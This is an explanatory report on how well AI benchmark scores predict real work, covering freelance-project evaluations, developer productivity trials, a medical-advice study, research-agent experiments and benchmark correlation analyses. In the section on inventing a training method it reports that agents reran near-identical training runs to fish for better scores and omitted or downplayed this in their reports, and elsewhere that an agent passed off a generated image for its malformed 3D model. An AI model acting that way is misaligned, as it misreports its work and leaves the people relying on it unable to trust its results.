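*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports much less favourable results. It uses 240 projects, most of them past jobs by freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours. Each project comes with the client's brief, the input files and the finished human work.

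Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. They instead asked human evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job, and whether it satisfied the brief as well as the freelancer's work did. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

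The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence that their judgments were reliable than it seems, because two people who each rejected 97.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The evaluators mostly agreed that the work was unacceptable, and the examples make that judgment plausible.

The best agent at the launch in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 the rate had risen to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluation finished, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

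Better models account for only part of the increase. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, while the later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. But extra time and software were evidently not enough on their own, since Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% even after the developers had added both.

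The Center for AI Safety also tested an AI judge on the same work that people evaluated. The developers adjusted the judge until it matched the human evaluators' average of 3.3% for four earlier models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. If the AI judge were the benchmark's grader, A2 − A3 would be about 12 points for GPT-5.5 and 10 points for Opus 4.8.

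The judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it greatly exaggerated their progress. Opus 4.8 beat the earlier average by 5 points according to people and by more than 15 according to the judge. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own 3D model, which was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this, which current agents are weak at using.

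### Two answers for one model

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval but in only 6.3% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks compare the model's work with a professional's, so human judgement alone can't explain the difference. The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing tasks that produce text and office files, whereas the Remote Labor Index has more image, video and 3D design work. Its projects are also longer on average, at 29 hours compared with 7, although the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer ones.

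Judging whether a model's work will be good enough therefore requires evidence from similar work. For example, an accountant would learn little from the 6.3%, and an animator little from the 84.9%.

The newest models have had one small test of this kind, in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two newer ones named in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Partial marks can make a model look close to replacing a worker even when somebody would still have to finish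 most of the work it hands in.

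## What changes when models work with people and on open-ended tasks?

A benchmark task usually comes with a clear goal and all the information needed to reach it. The model works alone, and a wrong answer harms nobody. At work, a manager may not know exactly what they want, a customer may leave out a necessary detail, and a project may last for months. Users may word a request poorly or ignore a good answer, and a mistake may lose data or harm a patient. But a colleague can also help by answering the model's questions, pointing out an error and asking for another attempt. A3 − A4 is the net effect of these conditions, and it is negative when the help outweighs the obstacles.

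Suppose a share *s* of the model's first attempts are acceptable, the user notices a bad one with probability *d*, and the model then fixes it with probability *r*. The success rate in use is

A4 = *s* + (1 − *s*)*dr*.

If *s* is 45% and both *d* and *r* are 30%, success rises to 50%, as in the invented table of five rates. If users also ignore or misapply one good answer in five, success falls to 40%. Most field studies measure time or output rather than success rates, so we can't calculate A3 − A4 from them, but they can show whether people get more done with a model that scores well.

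### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

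Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, though the size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4% (15% less to 9% more). Neither reduction is statistically significant by itself. If the two estimates for the original group are independent, the change from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less in the second is about 2.3 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce.

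Better tools probably explain part of the shift, since many developers took up coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025. But METR considers the new estimate unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

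Measured time savings are lower when developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten five-hour tasks, and AI saves four hours on each of four tasks and nothing on the other six. AI cuts the total from 50 hours to 34, or by 32%. If the developer withholds two of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving falls to 20%.

Time was also hard to measure. Some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

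Surveys avoid these problems, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in the first trial did. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew how wrong those developers had been.

A third design gives everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a program that fine-tunes a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI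 than without it. The task also had a single measurable goal, which many jobs lack.

### Twice as many pull requests

Company records can cover far more work than a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work did not rise.

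To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began to use it. Their main model has the form

log(*y*) = *a* + *m* + *b* × (uses AI) + *c* × log(1 + past use),

where *y* is one developer's pull requests in one month. The term *a* is that developer's usual level, and *m* covers whatever affected the whole company that month. "Past use" is the number of lines AI had written for the developer so far. Starting to use AI added 0.11 to the logarithm, or about 12% more pull requests. Accumulated use had added another 0.27 by April 2026. The total of 0.38 means that output was *e*^0.38 = 1.46 times as high.

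The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, mainly in early 2026. It could have come from better models and automated reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI. He and colleagues therefore estimate AI's effect at between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose how much to use AI. The most productive ones may have used it more simply because they wrote more code. Two methods that compare AI users only with people who had not yet started using it gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

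The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The flat revert rate is weaker evidence about quality because people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet and working code that a strict maintainer would have sent back.

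The gain was concentrated in newer code. Developers who adopted AI wrote 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that was not significant. This may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, where developers worked on old projects they knew well and used weaker tools.

### From code to finished software

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, to find out how far the gains carry through to finished software. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. These are the combined effects of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work unsupervised:

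| Output | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits thus came with a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, final output is

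*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *X* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. A coding benchmark tests the part of the job where AI already helps most, so further gains on it may add little to what a team releases.

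More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps on four large marketplaces, but no rise in those apps' total use during their first three months. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them. The data exclude most software that companies build for internal use, which may already have users waiting for it.

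### Medical advice

Tests and colleagues catch many mistakes in software, but a member of the public with a medical question may have no such help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how 1,298 people in the UK used models to assess symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly out of breath (University of Oxford, 2026). Participants named conditions that could explain the symptoms and chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use any source.

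EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that models given the scenarios directly identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. That is a drop of at least 60 percentage points for conditions and 12 for actions from the models' results alone.

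Users often left out symptoms that the models needed, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds of the conversations. When they did mention one, users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. Roughly half of the 60-point loss therefore came from conversations in which the model never mentioned a relevant condition, and the other half came from users not picking out one that it had mentioned.

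The two losses also differ in importance. Someone who can't name a brain haemorrhage but calls an ambulance has made the decision that matters. The models got that decision right only 56.3% of the time even when given the full scenario, although models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Much of the gap between exam scores and the quality of the advice therefore has nothing to do with the user.

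The participants were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own symptoms, and real patients might answer follow-up questions better. The models also date from 2024. A newer model might ask about missing symptoms and state its advice more clearly, but a higher exam score would not be evidence of that, because exam questions list the symptoms and don't require the model to persuade a patient.

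### Messy tasks

METR tried to measure some of these conditions in its 2025 study of time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by giving each task a "messiness" score. A task gets one point for each of 16 properties that make work harder to turn into a test, such as mistakes that can't be undone, a situation that changes while the agent works, or instructions that don't explain how the result will be judged.

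Among tasks that take people equally long, agents' success rate was about 8 percentage points lower for each additional point of messiness. However, success rates improved over time at a similar pace on the more and less messy tasks.

METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points for messiness, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The drop of 8 percentage points in success per point of messiness can't continue that far, because the predicted success rate for a task that starts at 50% at average messiness would fall below zero before the task reached 10 points. The relationship is also only a correlation, since messy tasks may be difficult in other ways, and it was measured on agents from early 2025 or before. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported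 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Inventing a training method

Two experiments from 2026 gave agents research projects of this messier kind. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way to train language models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with a method people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' models had not seen this method.

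GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. On a more generous reading, Sol reached 35%, but its method slowed training, and most of that advantage disappeared when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time. Sol also seems to have relied on methods it had already learned.

Both agents exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. The same bias arises when a company publishes only its best test result. Fable 5 described the repeats in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's report left them out. Anyone using such an agent would have to check its experiments as well as read its conclusions, which takes up some of the time the agent saves.

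Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the best score by partly rebuilding that method, but still fell short of the original. So the agents were held back by trouble carrying out a good idea they already knew, as well as by a lack of ideas.

### Answering an open research question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a less clearly defined goal. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting changes in tables of data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and the open web to answer each question with a paper worthy of a leading conference. The original authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a six-point scale, both clear rejections.

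The agents did all the engineering without human help. They repaired faulty GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But they failed at deciding what to do. In the personas project, the agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on the first after five hours. In the other project, the agent tried several ways to detect a change and, when they failed, concluded that no such method could work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

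The results don't show how well people would do under the same conditions. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and nobody asked a human researcher to answer one in six days. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But the graders mainly objected to poorly chosen data and unsupported conclusions, and the unspent budgets suggest that more time would not have helped much. GPT-5.6 Sol made most of the same mistakes when the team repeated one of the projects with different software.

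Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. The same limits may have held it back in Epoch's experiment, so its failure there may not show what the underlying model could do.

These failures don't contradict the new mathematical results of 2026. A proof is either valid or not, so a system can keep trying until a checker accepts one, but an agent writing a research paper has to judge for itself whether the evidence is good enough. A similar agent had earlier built and released an iPhone app on its own, but that task, like a proof, has a recognisable end point.

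One agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project's repository. The grade for the paper did not depend on this, but in a company it could cause a security breach. If a correct result is worth *B* and an undetected mistake costs *C*, using the agent pays only when its success rate is above

*C*/(*B* + *C*).

If one mistake does as much harm as 19 successes do good, an agent must succeed more than 95% of the time to do more good than harm. An agent can therefore have the same benchmark score on two jobs but be worth using for only one of them.

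### When feedback helps

Feedback improves the success rate only if somebody notices the failure and the model can correct it. In the Oxford trial, users often couldn't tell which suggestion was right, so *d* was low. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, *d* was high, since AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But *r* was close to zero, because the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments.

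Software work often provides better feedback, because a failing test identifies a problem that an agent can then try to fix. People can also learn how to work with the tools. In He and colleagues' study, the heaviest users of AI wrote about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users wrote no more than before. Some of that difference may be because busy developers use AI more.

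Models have become better at learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an earlier test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complex board game 30 times, kept notes, and did not improve. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games. If this ability carries over to office work, a test that allows one attempt would underestimate a model that does the same job every week and receives corrections.

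## Do models with higher scores still do better on other work?

A buyer choosing between two models needs to know only which one is better, so it doesn't matter if both scores are too high. The buyer cares about predictive validity, which is how well a test's scores forecast performance on some other task.

A test can have predictive validity without construct validity. A spelling test contains no history, but it might predict pupils' history marks because pupils who read a lot do well in both. Similarly, a school arithmetic test could measure reasoning poorly and still help someone choose a model for legal work.

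### Scores that rise together

The best argument for benchmarks is that models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, even when the subjects have little in common. The scores in this table are invented:

| Model | Arithmetic | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Q | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| R | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| S | 86% | 70% | 80% |
| T | 88% | 78% | 77% |
| U | 90% | 74% | 74% |

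A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (both rise along an exact line). The correlation between the arithmetic and law scores here is 0.99. Using a line fitted to these scores, one could estimate a model's law score to within 5 points from its arithmetic score alone.

Psychologists find the same pattern in people's test results and summarise it with a general factor, a single number *g* for each person. Applied to models, with every test rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the idea is

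score of model *m* on test *t* = λₜ × *g*ₘ + remainder.

The loading λₜ measures how strongly scores on test *t* depend on the general factor, *g*, and its square is the share of the variation in those scores that *g* accounts for. With a loading of 0.8, *g* accounts for 64% of the variation. Because *g* is a summary of the scores, a strong general factor doesn't prove that models have a single underlying ability.

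Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in 591 models listed on the Hugging Face website, most of them small. They used 12 tests, including GSM8K and sets of questions on history, ethics and health. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. GSM8K scores correlated at 0.68 with scores on European history. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

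Some of this agreement comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, so a model that handled that format badly would do badly on all nine. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and Ilić and Gignac say that the narrow selection may have inflated the factor. Many of the tests were also long, which reduces random error, but the average correlation among the six shortest was still 0.63. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, so scores on tests with similar content aren't always strongly correlated.

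The pattern also holds for newer models and harder tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank models and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so the rankings agreed only slightly less across categories.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

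If one number describes most of the differences between models, researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all 1,324 known scores.

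The formula shows why models that differ in capability can score similarly on an easy benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. They anchored the scale with WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous sentences, which has *D* = 0 and α = 1, so the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with *D* = 2.5 and α = 3, the two models would score 6% and 61%.

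Ho and colleagues also tried to predict METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The line had an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting the average for every model. Among the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so it predicted worse than the average would have, even though many of METR's tasks also involve software.

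This is good evidence for combining benchmarks, but the test was fairly easy. Ho and colleagues chose the test models at random, so both groups included older and newer models. Time horizons have risen steadily, so a line based on release dates alone would probably have predicted them well too.

A single scale also misses some differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the scale predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI, which now maintains an index built with this method, warns that a highly specialised model can get a low rating on it despite being very capable in its own field.

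Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a general dimension captured about half of the variation in its data. The next dimension, only borderline significant, distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

That pattern is relevant to why scores rise together. Models might have one deep ability that improves everything, or developers might be working separately on many abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce high correlations among popular benchmarks, but only a deep ability would help with work that developers have neglected. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

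### Does paid work need a score of its own?

Leaderboards now include benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. If the general factor already determines results on these benchmarks, a buyer could ignore them and use the overall average. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested whether it does, using scores that the firm Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The data cover 12 benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks are "economic": GDPval (OpenAI's collection of professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line) and two tests of agents from the τ-Bench family. The main results use only the 96 configurations that have scores on all 12 benchmarks.

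The general pattern was even stronger than in the older studies. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and the first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share (the common variance). That figure can't be compared directly with Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%, which is a share of all the variation.

Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the first factor (R² = 0.505). When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With 96 configurations, the size of this fall is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7). The adjustment also removes real progress, because newer models are better partly for reasons that matter to users. But the part that remains is what matters to someone choosing between two models released in the same month, since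 the date can't distinguish them.

Zhu then asked in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something separate.

The structural test checks whether the scores contain a second factor. In the original scores, the strongest dimension accounted for as much variation as 9.53 of the 12 benchmarks. The second accounted for only 0.91 benchmarks' worth, below the 1.57 needed to count as a factor under Zhu's rule, which sets the threshold using random data of the same size. After the adjustment for release date, again only one factor passed, so this test found no separate factor for the economic benchmarks.

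The predictive test hides one economic benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other 11:

| Information used | Variation explained in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale only | 45.9% |
| Plain average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77.1% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 80.8% |

The three factors predicted performance on the economic benchmarks better than the average did. The improvement was statistically significant, with mean squared error falling by 0.037 (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.055). By this test, performance on those benchmarks depends on more than one general ability.

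The results differ because the predictive test can detect much smaller effects than the structural test. To pass the structural test, a group of benchmarks must share enough variation to stand out from random data, which is hard with 96 configurations. The predictive test needs only a small, reliable reduction in error. For example, if models that are good at coding do slightly better on GDPval than other models with the same average score, a separate coding score will improve the prediction even though coding doesn't form its own factor.

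However, the predictive result doesn't show that paid work is special. The three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. When Zhu predicted an economic benchmark, the other 11 included the three remaining economic ones, so we can't tell from this test how well academic scores alone would have predicted it. The result also reversed with decision-tree methods, although those were less accurate overall.

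A plain average captures 77.1% of the differences between models on these four benchmarks, which may be the most useful result for a buyer. The extra factors add less than four percentage points. But release timing and scale alone account for nearly 46%, without any test scores.

### Why rankings can hold when levels fall

A new test ranks models in the same order as an old one if each model's new score depends only on its old score and rises with it. The best model then stays best, however low the new scores are. Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, values benchmarks for their rankings because these often stay the same when the data changes.

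The re-collected ImageNet photographs come close to this ideal. Recht and colleagues found that the new scores roughly followed

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scored 80% on the old photographs would therefore score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scored 60% would score about 46%. Both scores would fall by more than 10 points, but the first model would still score higher.

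Accuracy likely fell because the new photographs were slightly harder for every model. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, accuracy returned almost to the old level. Newer models also lost less accuracy than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop.

Even here, models with close scores changed order. The top model on the old photographs, with 82.9%, came third on the new ones, and the model in fourth place, with 82.5%, came first. Both models' scores on the new photographs rounded to 72.2%, each with a margin of error of about one point. The ranking of 65 or so models can therefore be stable overall even if the order at the top is almost arbitrary.

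Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. The main network designs of the ImageNet years ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. However, the team trained every network from scratch on the new data, so the result applies to designs that had the same training, unlike the language models on a leaderboard.

Hardt's group tested whether unequal preparation explains why language-model rankings are less stable. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and ranked them on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties,

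share of pairs in the same order = (1 + τ)/2.

For the models as released, τ averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The team then trained every model on practice questions for each benchmark before testing it. Average τ rose to 0.76, or 88% of model pairs, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreement rose from about 78% of model pairs to 92%. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement for the same two benchmarks with a method that needs no separate training questions.

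Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from preparation rather than from lasting differences in what models can learn. A company that trains a model on its own documents can expect rankings to carry over better than one that uses the model without further training. All the models in this experiment were small, though, and the frontier models that most people use may differ less in preparation, or differ in other ways.

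Combining many benchmarks into one ranking creates another problem, which Hardt compares to the difficulties of designing a voting system. Suppose a leaderboard orders models by their average place on three tests. Model X places 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.33, and model Y places 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.67, so X leads. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tests but finish between Y and X on the third. X now places 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while Y's places stay the same, so Y leads even though neither model's scores have changed. Ranking by average score avoids this reversal, but the result then depends on how the leaderboard scales and weights each test.

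### How often anyone checks

Most of the studies above use existing scores because benchmark developers rarely test whether their own benchmark predicts anything else. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks cited by Zhu, found that 53.4% came with evidence of construct validity. The others may still be valid, but readers can't tell from the evidence provided. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

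Benchmarks also concentrate on a small part of the economy. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 39.7% of benchmarking effort goes to subjects such as mathematics and coding, while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs. High correlations among existing benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence about how models perform in jobs that few benchmarks resemble.

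### Commonsense tests and related tasks

A high average correlation can hide individual tasks that a benchmark doesn't predict. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, looked for such tasks by giving 23 open-weight models four popular tests of common sense. In one of them, HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The same models did eight other tasks that also require unstated everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request.

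The commonsense scores predicted performance consistently and fairly strongly on only two of the eight tasks. In one, the model must work out what a person with a mistaken belief will think or do. In the other, it must judge whether a sequence of physical events is possible. To check whether the commonsense tests add anything beyond general ability, Gevers and Daelemans predicted the results of model families left out of the fit. For the task on mistaken beliefs, predictions from model size and scores on unrelated tests had an R² of about −0.28, and adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For the task on physical events, adding them raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45.

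Results for the other six were mixed or poor. By one measure of performance, the models that were better at common sense were significantly worse at working out what a speaker implies. On average, models moved six places between the ranking on a commonsense test and the ranking on one of the other tasks. If the two rankings had nothing to do with each other, the expected move among 23 models would be

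(23² − 1)/(3 × 23) ≈ 7.7 places.

So the commonsense rankings were, on average, only modestly better than a random order.

Part of this disorder is probably noise. The smallest of the eight tasks has 31 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The models also come from older families such as Pythia, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and some may have been too weak for the harder tasks. But noise can't easily explain why the predictions worked for one task with about 100 questions and failed for another of the same size.

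Gevers and Daelemans also used revised versions of the four tests, in which researchers had removed faulty questions or changed the wording. These mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and were no better at predicting performance on the other tasks. The reworded WinoGrande, which Gevers and Daelemans had written with two colleagues, was a worse predictor than the original. Its rank correlation with the task on mistaken beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original.

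### Tests written for an occupation

Wan and colleagues tried to make a test that more closely resembles real work. They used the US government's list of occupations and their tasks, and had GPT-5-mini play a worker asking for help with one of those tasks. Another model checked that each request was realistic and complete. They produced 50 requests for each of 43 occupations in GDPval. An AI judge then compared ten models' answers with a reference model's.

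The average rank correlation between these scores and GDPval scores for the same occupations was 0.67. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the model that scores higher on an occupation's test would also score higher on GDPval in about 74% of random pairs. In most comparisons, the new tests predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, though not every difference was statistically significant. Wan and colleagues estimate that their requests cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's.

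The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only ten models. For a single occupation, a value of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than averaging 43 independent samples would, because the same ten models appear in every occupation. Those models, which include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also several generations old.

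### Predicting a test with a test

In nearly all of these studies, the "other work" is another benchmark. Scores on two benchmarks can correlate strongly because both leave out the same difficulties of real work, such as customers who forget to mention a detail. That correlation can't show whether either score would predict success when those difficulties arise.

The few comparisons with human judgement are less encouraging. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) plots scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, against scores on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Users often did not prefer the model that did better on the puzzles. But users vote partly on style, so their votes are imperfect evidence of a model's usefulness.

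The project maintainers who reviewed AI patches for METR judged something closer to real work. Across the five models in that study, time horizons based on the tests and on the maintainers' judgments had a rank correlation of about 0.46. This fits the view that models with higher scores do better work, but the study is far too small to show how strong the link is, and a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

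### Two close rivals

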